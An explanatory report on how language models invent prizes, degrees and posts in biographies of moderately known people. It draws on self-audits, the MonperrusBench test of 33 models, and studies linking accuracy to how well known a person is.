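# Invented Honours and Affiliations in Language Models' Biographies of Moderately Known People

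## What counts as an invented honour or affiliation?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by continuing the text they are given. When a user asks a chatbot who someone is, it usually writes a short biography. Some of these biographies contain prizes the person never won, degrees from universities they never attended, or posts they never held. Researchers class such errors as hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Most measurements of hallucination about people concern birth dates, birthplaces or whole biographies. Few concern honours and posts specifically, so much of the reasoning about them relies on evidence about related facts.

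Suppose a user asks about Ilse Marchbanks, a fictional historian, and the chatbot returns this:

> Ilse Marchbanks is a British historian of lighthouses and a lecturer at the University of Hull. She completed her PhD at the University of Cambridge and wrote *Lamps on the Shoal* (2018). She is a Fellow of the Royal Historical Society and received a Philip Leverhulme Prize for her research on maritime labour.

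Marchbanks does teach at Hull, and she did write the book. Her doctorate is from Leeds. She has never been elected to a learned society or won a prize. The biography also omits the four years she spent editing the main journal in her field.

The fellowship and the prize are *honours*, which are awards, prizes, fellowships, titles and elected memberships. Hull, Leeds, Cambridge and the journal are *affiliations*, which are posts, employers, degree-granting institutions and other formal ties to an organisation. Cambridge is a *substitution*, a false value in place of a true one, because Marchbanks has a doctorate from a different university. The fellowship and the prize are *additions*, because she has no fellowship or prize. The missing editorship is an *omission*, a true and notable honour or affiliation that the text leaves out.

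Whether an invented honour counts as an addition or a substitution depends on how narrowly kinds of honour are defined. If Marchbanks had won a small local-history prize, the Leverhulme would be a substitution if all prizes are one kind, but an addition if national research prizes are a separate kind. Anyone who counts these errors has to define the kinds beforehand. They also have to decide how to treat vague praise. "Leading historian" is hard to check, but "award-winning historian" claims an unnamed honour and would be false for Marchbanks.

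*Abstention* means that the model tells the user it does not know instead of answering. It can cover a whole person or a single detail, as in "I have no reliable information about her education". Leaving out the doctorate without saying so would not count, because the reader could not tell that anything was missing.

### How a model writes a biography

A model writes a biography one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on patterns in the training text. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the lengthened text becomes the input for the next step. In a biography of Marchbanks, after "She completed her PhD at the University of", Leeds, Cambridge and Oxford all get some probability. The software picks one without checking a record of her degrees, and the sentence reads equally well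 whichever it picks.

A model's answers are partly random, so they can change from one attempt to the next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

OpenAI attributes such errors to the limits of what models can learn from patterns in their training text. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. Birthdays follow no pattern, and the training text doesn't label statements as true or false. Honours probably fall between the two, because patterns narrow down which prizes historians win but don't reveal whether a particular historian won a particular prize. An invented prize therefore tends to suit the person, unlike a wrong birthday, which is arbitrary.

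All this describes answers from *memory*, meaning what training left in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A chatbot with *web search* first fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the model then writes token by token as before. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, had a hallucination rate of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it on FActScore. This test splits a biography into *atomic claims* (single statements that a checker can mark true or false) and looks for support for each in a reference source such as Wikipedia. Both figures cover all kinds of facts about a person, so neither gives a rate for honours alone.

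Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model's token probabilities. Later training, often on example answers or ratings of answers, turns it into a chat model, and developers can use this stage to teach it when to abstain. Ellinger and Groh (2026) describe one method in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*. They asked models when and where prominent people were born and died, and drew 20 answers to each question. If at least 16 answers agreed on something, even if only the year or the country, they trained the model to give that much detail and no more. If the answers were usable but fewer than 16 agreed on anything, they trained it to reply "I don't know". Accuracy on dates, counting correct but coarser answers as accurate, rose by between 9 and 42 percentage points in all four models they tested.

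For Marchbanks, a coarser answer might be that she took her doctorate at an English university, which is true. It is less clear how the method would handle a list of prizes, because prizes don't have natural levels of precision the way dates have day, year and century, and even "she has won an award" would still be false.

### Popularity, and the people in the middle

In this field, *popularity* means how much people have written about someone, because models learn from text. Outsiders can rarely count a person's mentions in the training text, so researchers use proxies. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the average monthly views of a Wikipedia page as a proxy for how often its subject appeared in training. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a hallucination test, combines page views with other counts, including page length, the number of outside databases that list the subject, and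 the number of statements about the subject in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Other proxies are the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the person, academic citations, and mentions in a collection of web pages.

Researchers then divide the scale into bands, but disagree on the boundaries. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) and *SpanUQ* (2026) both use monthly page views but start the middle band at different points, while *Beyond Questions* (2026) counts Wikidata statements.

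| Study | Proxy | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* | Monthly page views | under 1,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | over 100,000 |
| *SpanUQ* | Monthly page views | under 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | over 100,000 |
| *Beyond Questions* | Wikidata statements | under 20 | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |

Someone whose Wikipedia page draws 5,000 views a month is in the middle band of one study and the bottom band of another, so two findings about "the middle" may describe different people. A larger problem is that a lecturer like Marchbanks would probably have no Wikipedia page, which leaves her off the page-view scales. She still has a staff page, some articles, a few book reviews and a library catalogue entry. A *moderately known person* is someone like her, with a real but small written record, such as a working academic, a journalist or a writer with a few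 books. Many such people would fall in the lowest band of a study built on Wikipedia, or outside it.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tried to measure which names models recognise. They gave 36 models the names of 4,685 people and things, each with a short description such as role, employer and field. A model counted as recognising a name only if its answer included a specific, correct fact that could not be guessed from the description. Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates scored above 0.95, meaning that nearly every model recognised them. Fictional people scored 0.02 or less. Working researchers averaged 0.40, or roughly 14 of the 36 models, and computer science faculty averaged 0.55. Citation counts and similar measures explained only about a fifth of the differences among 603 researchers, so they are a poor guide to whether a model will recognise a given academic.

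Those scores identify the middle group but don't measure invention, because an answer can count as recognition on the strength of one correct fact even if it also includes a false prize.

This combination of a correct outline and missing detail distinguishes moderately known people from both the famous and the unknown. For a laureate, the training text repeats the main honours many times. For a complete unknown, the model has no information linked to the name, which gives a well-trained model an obvious reason to abstain. For Marchbanks, the model may state her field and employer correctly but have no specific information about her prizes. OpenAI similarly notes that a model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

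*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an example involving an event, a computer security contest at a Chinese university called Hackergame. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly described the contest as real but made up the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen genuine challenges from the 2023 contest. Who counts as moderately known therefore depends on the model as well as the person. As models store more, some people will move out of the middle group and more obscure people will move into it. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the subfield and one real work or affiliation of researchers with 10 to 50 citations, so many people are still too obscure to be in the middle group.

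### Outdated, confused and copied facts

Some false statements in a biography are outdated rather than invented, because they were once true. Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the Nobel Peace Prize. The chatbot denied that she had, suggested the Sakharov Prize instead, and repeated the denial after Earp pasted in a New York Times passage that mentioned the Nobel. The award was only a few months old, and the model's training text had very probably ended before it. Machado is much better known than the people this report covers, but the same lag affects an academic who changed jobs last year. Dates can distinguish outdated claims from invented ones. If Marchbanks had left Hull, "lecturer at Hull" would be outdated, whereas the Cambridge doctorate is invented because she never had one.

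*Namesake confusion* attributes facts about one person to another with the same or a similar name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belonged to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average, and had models write biographies from Wikipedia passages about them. One biography of the explorer John Hemming included a physics degree from Magdalen College, Oxford, that belongs to a different John Hemming. Every statement in it had support somewhere on Wikipedia, so it scored 100% on FActScore. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may separate namesakes better. The example is still useful because it concerns an affiliation and the error occurred even though the models had the source text. To tell this error from an invention, a checker has to look for a namesake for whom the claim is true.

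A model can also repeat a falsehood that originated with a person. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recounts that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours. A reader posted a chatbot answer on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) that correctly described the contest as fictitious. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, also found several chatbots repeating false claims that were circulating online.

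Copying is the hardest of these to rule out, because a failed search does not prove that no page ever carried the claim. It is also getting harder to rule out. In June 2026 Josh Richman, on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page, named five nonexistent people whom a news site had quoted, within two months, as experts at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A model given such pages can copy an affiliation that an earlier model may have invented.

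### When the error flatters

People notice damaging errors quickly. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after Google's AI summary wrongly described him as a convicted sex offender. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported that the convictions came from articles about another man with the same surname. The organisers confronted MacIsaac, he objected in public, and Google apologised. He later sued the company, according to OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

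A conference host who reads out an invented fellowship has no reason to doubt it, and Marchbanks may never hear of it. The more ordinary the honour is for someone in her position, the less reason anyone has to look it up. ChatGPT kept including a Harvard master's degree in its biographies of one writer, who had taught at Harvard and called the error plausible in Prospect.

People read biographies to vet a source, introduce a speaker, shortlist a candidate or decide whose work to cite. Li and Shi assume, without testing it, that people making such decisions increasingly ask a model first. Links to sources help only those who open them, and Germain told Scientific American that readers of AI answers seldom do. Shao (2025) suggests in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that fluent, authoritative prose may itself encourage trust, but adds that this still needs empirical testing.

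The error can also harm the person described. If a hiring committee reads in a chatbot's biography that Marchbanks won the Leverhulme Prize, but doesn't find the prize on her CV, it can reasonably conclude that the chatbot was wrong. But if the claim has already been copied into a conference programme or onto a publisher's author page, the committee may suspect that she put it there.

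## What have people found in the biographies models wrote of them?

In a *self-audit*, people read a model's biography of themselves and mark what is false. Marchbanks could mark the Leverhulme Prize as false without looking it up, because she knows she never won it. Nearly all the direct evidence on invented honours comes from self-audits. The first ones appeared within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, usually as blog posts or magazine columns about a single answer. Besides false honours and affiliations, the biographies often contain invented *works*, such as books, articles and testimony.

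### The accounts from 2023

In *Who is the bigger liar?* (22 February 2023), an American writer on word origins discussed a 334-word biography that ChatGPT had written of him. It correctly gave his field, his blog and one book. The rest described someone British, with a birthplace in Essex, a degree in French and German from Sheffield, a master's from Edinburgh, jobs at the dictionary publishers Chambers Harrap and Oxford University Press, and an OBE, a British state honour. He in fact comes from New Jersey, studied political science at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania, and took a master's in national security policy at George Washington University.

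The two degrees are substitutions, and the OBE and the dictionary jobs are additions. The biography also omitted his doctorate in medieval English from Toronto, probably the credential most relevant to his writing. The errors are consistent with one another, since an OBE would look odd in an American's biography but suits a British lexicographer with two British degrees. When he asked for sources, ChatGPT gave three web addresses. Two led to pages that don't exist, and the third to a UK National Archives page about an eighteenth-century baronet.

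Journalists began posting their own results the same month. Mark Serrels of CNET found himself credited with a book he had not written. A writer at Startup Daily, an Australian news site, then asked ChatGPT the same question about himself. The answer included invented books about sea rescues and celebrity secrets, work for GQ, and television appearances he had never made. A few weeks earlier, he had asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and the answer was close to an abstention, calling him "a relatively unknown journalist". The difference could be due to the wording of the question, a change to the model, or chance.

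Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar, is the Prospect writer whose biographies kept including a Harvard master's. He has written the magazine's monthly column on information technology since December 2021 (*Recent Writing, as of March 2026*), and described there how he asked ChatGPT for his biography many times. Sometimes it gave him a doctorate from MIT instead. His only degree is a bachelor's, but he had taught at both universities, so each answer put a real institution in the wrong role. The false degrees count as additions if graduate degrees are treated as a separate category, and as substitutions if all degrees are grouped together. The error recurred across his attempts, so it was not a one-off product of chance.

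Zuckerman also asked friends to try. ChatGPT wrote that some of them had won a MacArthur fellowship, the American award often called a "genius grant". It also wrote that several who taught computer science had won Nobel prizes, although there is no Nobel for that subject. Zuckerman called the pattern an "upgrade", meaning that the errors made people look more impressive. In the column, Zuckerman doesn't name the friends or say how many there were.

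In *When ChatGPT Writes Bios for People, They're Littered With Fabrications*, Harrison Dupré collected similar answers about staff at the technology site Futurism. ChatGPT correctly described Jon Christian, the managing editor, as a journalist covering technology and science, then added several awards and a teaching post at Columbia University. It wrote that Harrison Dupré herself had studied physics and computer science at MIT, written "several influential books" and made Forbes's "30 under 30" list. The awards, the Forbes listing and the Columbia post are additions. MIT is a substitution if she has a degree from somewhere else, but she doesn't say in the article whether she does.

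Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College in California, found that his job there was the only correct statement in the biography ChatGPT wrote of him. ChatGPT had added consulting posts at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations Development Program, and a 2010 Founder's Award from Claremont Graduate University. Unlike Christian's unnamed awards, this one has a year and an awarding body, which makes it look copied from a CV. When another writer, Bill Murray Jr., asked for sources for his own false biography, ChatGPT gave none and called the information "commonly known and publicly available".

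Josh Bernoff, a business author, published in full ChatGPT's 142-word answer to "Who is Josh Bernoff?" He counted 11 falsehoods in *ChatGPT lies about me* and, a day later, 14 in the same text in *Why ChatGPT lies about me*. Seven concern his reputation or expertise, such as "well-known" and "recognized expert". One is that he wrote several bestsellers, when he co-wrote one. Two are that he contributed to The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times, which have only quoted him. He got the last four by counting the degree and the university separately for an MBA from Harvard Business School and a BA in classics from Harvard College.

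Of the "14 lies in 142 words" in a model's biography of Bernoff, only about four concern honours or affiliations: an MBA he doesn't have, a wrong bachelor's degree (his is in mathematics from Penn State) and two false ties to newspapers. None of the 14 is a false award, so a headline figure like this is a poor measure of how often a model invents honours.

Bernoff invited readers to find the errors before he revealed them. One reader could not find any. Another correctly rejected both Harvard degrees but thought Bernoff had a doctorate from MIT. Bernoff says only that he studied in the doctoral programme there. People working from a rough impression of someone's career evidently make this kind of mistake too.

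In May 2023 a blogger reported in *AI hallucinations* (2023) that ChatGPT had falsely credited them with the $100,000 Ruth Lilly Poetry Prize. At the end of that month Herb Lin, who researches cyber policy at Stanford, published *Errors From ChatGPT* (Lin, 2023), an annotated transcript that is the most carefully checked account of the year. ChatGPT correctly described his earlier post at the National Research Council but also wrote that he had taught at Berkeley and Johns Hopkins. He had given lectures at Berkeley but never held a teaching post there, and he had never taught or spoken at Johns Hopkins.

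ChatGPT also stated that Lin had testified to the House science committee and the Senate intelligence committee. He had testified four times since joining Stanford in 2015, but never to either committee. The answer left out all of his real testimony and his fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford.

Lin asked ChatGPT for a citation and traced it. The date matched a real Senate hearing where the witnesses were the heads of intelligence agencies, but the document number belonged to a hearing on cosmetics. ChatGPT had also cited an article supposedly by Lin and Greg Shannon, in a real journal that had no article on those pages. Lin wrote that the answers were plausible enough to make him wonder whether he had testified after all. People who check their own biographies rely on memory, which is very reliable for a Nobel prize but less so for a committee appearance or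 a guest lecture years ago.

Accounts from the next two years are more scattered, and most concern other kinds of error. Shaviro (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Musician*, describes ChatGPT calling him a musician, which is a false occupation rather than a false honour. In The Tyee's *ChatGPT Me* (2025), a writer who had spent years researching a biography of the ballet director Oleg Vinogradov asked ChatGPT-5 about Vinogradov's career and got 1,000 words of "spotty, inaccurate and just plain wrong biography". A biographer can check a career almost as closely as its owner can, though this was not a self-audit. *Robot Hallucinations*, written during a 2025 dispute over the use of ChatGPT by the science fiction convention Worldcon, gives a clearer example of false honours. It reports two German prizes attributed to its author, who had neither won nor been nominated for them.

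### MonperrusBench

Nearly all these people tested one product, ChatGPT. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, tested many models on one person, himself. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), he sent them all the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" between April 2025 and February 2026. He used programming interfaces instead of the chat apps, and where possible he set the *temperature*, which controls how random each choice of token is, to zero. He read every biography himself and counted the statements he knew to be false. He also tried using models as automatic judges, but the counts are his own. He knows of nobody else with his name, so the errors are unlikely to come from confusion with a namesake.

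The results table lists 33 models, although the paper's text gives 29. Thirteen models made no errors, six made one or two, seven made four or five, and six made seven to nine. The remaining model, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, made at least ten. The median was two errors.

Three of the models invented honours for Monperrus. xAI's Grok 4 credited him with best-paper awards he never won and described him as a Distinguished Scientist of the Association for Computing Machinery. Grok 4, Grok 3 and gpt-oss-20b all described him as a laureate of the European Research Council, which awards large, competitive research grants.

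Wrong affiliations were more widespread. At least 11 models gave a wrong university, employer or research group. Monperrus lists these false institutions:

| Part of the biography | True value | False values |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | University of Rennes 1 | Bordeaux (Gemini 1.5 Flash), Lille (Qwen3-32B) |
| Postdoctoral post | TU Darmstadt | McGill (Gemini 3 Pro), Inria (Grok 4), Lille and Rennes (DeepSeek R1), Gothenburg (DeepSeek V3.1) |
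| Master's degree | not given | Lille 1 and École Centrale de Lille (DeepSeek R1), Rennes (GPT-4) |
| Other past or present university | not given | Bordeaux (Gemini 1.5 Flash), Paris-Saclay (GPT-4o), EPFL (o1-mini) |

Monperrus has a real doctorate and a real postdoctoral post, so the models that gave him false ones were replacing facts rather than adding to them. Most of the institutions they named are in France, where he took his doctorate. Two models assigned Rennes, which does belong in his biography, to the wrong part of his record, much as ChatGPT had done with Harvard and MIT for Zuckerman.

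Five models also made up a name for his research group, and no two chose the same one. But three models, built by two companies, gave him the ERC grant. It may be a common guess for a European computer scientist with a record like his. The models may also have learned it from the same faulty web page, a possibility Monperrus does not investigate.

Six models also credited him with software he had not written. His former students wrote one of these tools, RepairThemAll, and another, "AstOrGen", resembles Astor, a tool he did write.

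More than three of the 33 models may have invented honours, because the paper gives examples of errors from only 14 of the 20 models that made any. The other six, which include o4-mini and Kimi K2, made 25 errors in total according to the results table, and some of those could be invented prizes.

### Did thirteen models really get everything right?

Monperrus concludes from the thirteen biographies without these errors that models can avoid them. His abstract names GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models that made none. This is encouraging, but a biography may have no errors only because it makes few claims.

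The paper counts the errors in each biography but not the statements. By that count, a biography with one error in five statements (80% accurate) does better than one with two errors in 50 (96% accurate). This matters here because the longest answer was eight times as long as the shortest. The longest came from gpt-oss-20b, which made the most errors, and the shortest from gpt-5-nano, which made none.

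Some of the clean answers may also have been partial refusals. Monperrus lists twelve models that used the phrase "I don't have", and six of them are among the thirteen with no errors. Grok 4 and Qwen3-32B also used the phrase but made nine and seven errors, so it doesn't prove that a model abstained. Without the full answers, nobody can tell how much a model like gpt-5-nano wrote about Monperrus's career. qwen3-235b-a22b replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus treats this as a different kind of failure, and the results table omits that model.

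Omissions don't count against a model, so a biography could leave out every real prize and post that Monperrus has and still score zero errors. This is reasonable for a study of false statements, but it makes the ranking favour shorter biographies.

Comparisons between individual models are weaker still, because each gave only one answer. GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none. Gemini 2.0 Flash made none and the later Gemini 3 Pro made four. A temperature of zero removes most of the randomness from an answer, but slightly different wording, such as "Who is Martin Monperrus?", could still lead to different claims. Monperrus suspects smaller models invent specific details more often, but says this needs further study. His results are mixed, since GPT-4o made two errors and the smaller GPT-4o mini made none.

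All 33 biographies also describe the same man. Monperrus argues that he is representative of average individuals because he is not widely known, but as an academic with a long list of publications, he seems closer to the middle group. Even within that group, we can learn little from a French computer scientist's biographies about those of historians or journalists, who have different prizes and a different kind of written record. Monperrus plans to add more researchers.

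### Self-audits from mid-2026

In the summer of 2026, a website called In the Weights let people check how well language models know them. It asks several models who a person is and combines the answers into a score, according to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*. Two of The Decoder's journalists scored 175 and 262, against a top score of 996. The score reflects how strongly models recognise someone, not whether the details are right. *Do AI models know who you are?* (2026) calls it at best a rough estimate of consistency across models. Models can also agree on a false detail, as when three of them gave Monperrus the same false grant.

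Deric Bownds, who ran a biology laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison for many years, tried the site and then checked the facts himself. In *What six AI models do and don't know about me*, Bownds (2026) describes putting the same question to DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT. All five got the outline of his career right, but he estimates that about a third of DeepSeek's answer was invented. The answer listed him as a co-author of *Molecular Biology of the Cell*, a standard textbook, credited him with a 2022 book that does not exist, and named the wrong animal and chemical pathway for his vision research. Bownds reports no false honour or post.

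ChatGPT's answer was just as detailed, and Bownds found every detail correct, including his date of birth, his Harvard degrees and his time as chairman of the zoology department. He had expected a specific claim made by only one model to be a guess, but here it was true. Models had falsely credited Zuckerman and Bernoff with a Harvard degree, and a reader could not have told from the wording that only Bownds's degrees were real.

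Bownds attributes ChatGPT's accuracy to its training. He had used private browser sessions for three of the models to make web searches less likely. A private session hides the user's history, but it doesn't necessarily stop a chatbot from searching, so ChatGPT's correct details may have come from a web page. Grok and Gemini did use the web, and both gave the correct year for his retirement. He tested Claude later from a new account, because he had used it to help write the post, and its answer was also accurate.

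Fuccio, in *It's Time to Do Your LLM Visibility Test*, asked five chatbots four questions each about her work as a podcast consultant. She reports no invented awards or posts, though she was looking for recurring themes more than factual errors. She was struck that several answers made her work sound more senior than her own description does. Gemini called her an "adaptable media strategist", while she says she helps business podcasters communicate more clearly. She did not think either description was wrong. Such vague praise is hard to count. It may be what remains when a model stops inventing specific prizes, though one person's results can't establish that.

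Neither Bownds nor Fuccio found a false honour, so the newest models that invented one in these self-audits are Grok 4 and gpt-oss-20b, both from mid-2025. Newer models may invent fewer honours, web search may have helped, or a third or fourth person might have found one.

### Why the cases give no rate

The self-audits are good evidence that the error exists. Zuckerman knows whether he has a master's degree without relying on web pages or databases that may be missing or outdated. The same kinds of error also recur across independent tests. Models gave Zuckerman, Lin and Monperrus the wrong role at universities where they had taught, lectured or taken a different degree. Added honours usually suit the person's field, such as a poetry prize for a blogger who writes about poetry or an ERC grant for a European scientist, though the Nobel prizes given to computer scientists are an exception.

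Published accounts of these biographies are poor evidence of how often models invent honours, because people tend to publish a chatbot's answer when it is funny or alarming. Suppose 1,000 academics ask a model about themselves and 20 of them write about a false prize. Those 20 posts would look the same whether the other 980 biographies were accurate or hundreds of them also contained false prizes that nobody mentioned. The people who write these accounts are also mostly journalists, bloggers and professors, who have an audience for such a story and more text about them online than most people.

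A study can avoid this problem by recruiting people before anyone has seen the answers. For *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) built a tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name, and used it to audit eight models. A follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), reports two studies with 458 participants in total. For everyday people, GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 personal features with at least 60% accuracy. The same design would suit a study of invented honours. But these studies dealt with personal data in general, and mostly with people who have no public record, so their figures don't show how often a model would invent a prize for someone like Marchbanks.

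## How does the error rate vary with how well known the person is?

Language models make more mistakes about people who have been written about less. Researchers have found this repeatedly since 2022, both in biographies and in short factual questions. But a well-trained model often declines to answer when asked about a complete unknown, so it may make more false statements about Marchbanks than about an unknown person. There is much less evidence for this second claim.

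### Accuracy falls as people get more obscure

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, for a biography of each. Annotators split each biography into atomic claims. For instance, "Marchbanks is a British historian and a lecturer at Hull" would become three claims, about her nationality, occupation and post. Other annotators looked for each claim in English Wikipedia. A biography's score is the percentage of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over its biographies, not counting people it declined to write about.

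ChatGPT scored 58%, InstructGPT 42% and PerplexityAI 71%. Min and colleagues also sorted the people into five popularity bands, ranging from under 100 to 100,000 or more, based on page views or mentions in Wikipedia, whichever was higher. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's score fell by half over the same range, even though it could look people up.

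Some claims failed only because Wikipedia doesn't mention them. The team searched the whole web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about people in the two lowest bands and found that three were true. If one in ten of the failed claims about the most obscure people were true, ChatGPT's 16% would rise to about 24%, still far below 80%.

These scores cover every kind of claim, and Min and colleagues don't report honours or posts separately. In one of their examples, PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia lists him as its Pitcher of the Week. Min and colleagues also found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start. They suggest that common facts such as nationality and profession tend to come first, and that early errors lead to later ones. Prizes and fellowships often come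 last, as in the Marchbanks biography, so they probably fall in the less accurate part.

Models also answer short factual questions less accurately when the subject is less well known. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested ten models on 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, covering 16 kinds of fact. The strongest model, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% correctly overall but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, got about 15% of those 4,000 right. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects.

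Mallen and colleagues found that popularity made little difference to accuracy on questions about a subject's country, because a model can often guess the country from the name. It made more difference on questions about occupations, authors and film directors. They didn't test honours, but popularity probably makes more difference there too, because a model can guess almost nothing about someone's prizes from their name.

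### What has to be in the training text?

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted mentions in the training text instead of page views. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

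There is good evidence that the amount of relevant training text causes the difference. The team trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy on those questions dropped sharply where it had lost many documents. Questions about rare facts also don't seem to be harder in themselves. On a similar set of questions, people who could read the relevant text did best on the rarest facts.

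The model's accuracy depended on how many documents mentioned the subject and the answer together. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number that mentioned only one no longer predicted whether the model would be right. A person's overall popularity is therefore a rough guide to whether a model will get any single fact about them right. Dozens of book reviews might connect Marchbanks with lighthouses while only her staff page connects her with Leeds. A model could then describe her field well and still get her doctorate wrong.

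This explains substitutions and omissions better than additions. Every question in these sets has a true answer that the model could learn. Marchbanks has no prize, so the model would have to learn that she won none, and people seldom write that down. Evidence from short questions therefore applies fairly well to wrong universities but less well to invented prizes.

### Which academics do models recognise?

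In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024 on people much closer to Marchbanks in fame. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the names of 100,000 physicists and asked for each person's research areas, affiliations, collaborators and main contributions, or the reply "Not recognized". They then compared the profiles with OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

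Only 14.4% of Claude's outputs passed the check, against 10.4% of Gemini's and 3.0% of GPT-4o's. It is unclear whether these percentages include the people a model declined to profile. Elsewhere, the paper estimates that Claude recognised about 3% of the men and 1% of the women, which is hard to reconcile with a 14.4% pass rate across all 100,000 people. If the percentages cover only the profiles the models wrote, most of those profiles failed. A failed profile might contain invented facts, describe a namesake or not match closely enough.

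Recognition rose steeply with citations. Among physicists with at least 10,000 citations, Claude recognised 71% of the men and 57% of the women, while GPT-4o recognised 52% and 41%. After allowing for citations and career stage, physicists with a Wikipedia page were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to be recognised, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues also followed 53 physicists whose pages appeared between the training cutoffs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. Their chance of recognition rose by an estimated 27 percentage points compared with similar physicists.

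This test included affiliations, but the results don't give an error rate for them because replying "Not recognized" and naming the wrong university both counted as failing to recognise the physicist. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) similarly reports that models reproduced lists of co-authors more accurately for highly cited scholars, except in clinical medicine, where there was no significant difference.

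An honour alone does little to make its holder recognisable. Li and Shi found that the average gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 0.12 on their recognition scale, far below the 0.40 for working researchers. Winners of best-paper awards scored above working researchers. Li and Shi attribute this to people discussing the named paper that won the award, whereas a medal leaves little text behind. A model may therefore omit a true honour even when it was hard to win.

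### The test on 1,532 philosophers

In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, about 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. He compared its answers with Wikidata, then looked up any mismatches in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that he found in neither database.

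| Field | Answers in neither database |
|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 40% |
| Date of death | 73% |
| Date of birth | 73% |
| Place of birth | 80% |
| Field of work | 80% |
| Influenced by | 90% |

None of the six fields is an honour or an affiliation. The figures can also overstate how often the model was wrong, because a true answer can be missing from both databases. For Carl Stumpf, the model gave Franz Brentano as an influence, while Wikidata listed only Bernard Bolzano. The model's answer was reasonable, because Stumpf studied under Brentano. The 90% figure for influences is therefore probably much too high as an estimate of false answers. Dates are a better guide. A person has only one date of birth, so a mismatch usually means the model was wrong.

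Boudourides doesn't divide the philosophers by how well known they are, so his results don't show how the error rate changes with popularity. They show that a small model from 2025 could still get most birth dates wrong for a group of mostly obscure people. Larger models would probably do better.

### Errors about facts the model has learned

Popularity affects whether a model learns a fact, but a model can also fail to produce a fact it has learned. Jiang, Qi and colleagues studied this in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024), using Llama2-7B-chat, a small open model. They asked for the same fact in several ways and kept the cases where the model got it right with one wording and wrong with another. For example, the model supplied "mathematics" when given the start of a sentence about Isaac Barrow's expertise, but said his professional field was unclear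 when asked for it directly.

The team sorted about 200 such errors into wrong answers, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies. The mix was almost the same at every level of popularity. Subjects whose Wikipedia pages had under 10,000 views in a year accounted for 28 of the wrong answers, and subjects with over a million views accounted for another 28.

This result doesn't contradict the earlier studies. Jiang and colleagues left out facts the model had never learned, which are the main reason accuracy falls for obscure people. Their counts also show the kinds of error that occurred rather than the error rate in each band. When they looked at frequency, they found a weak tendency towards more errors on less popular subjects. For biographies, the result suggests that an unlucky wording can still produce a false answer about a famous, well-documented person.

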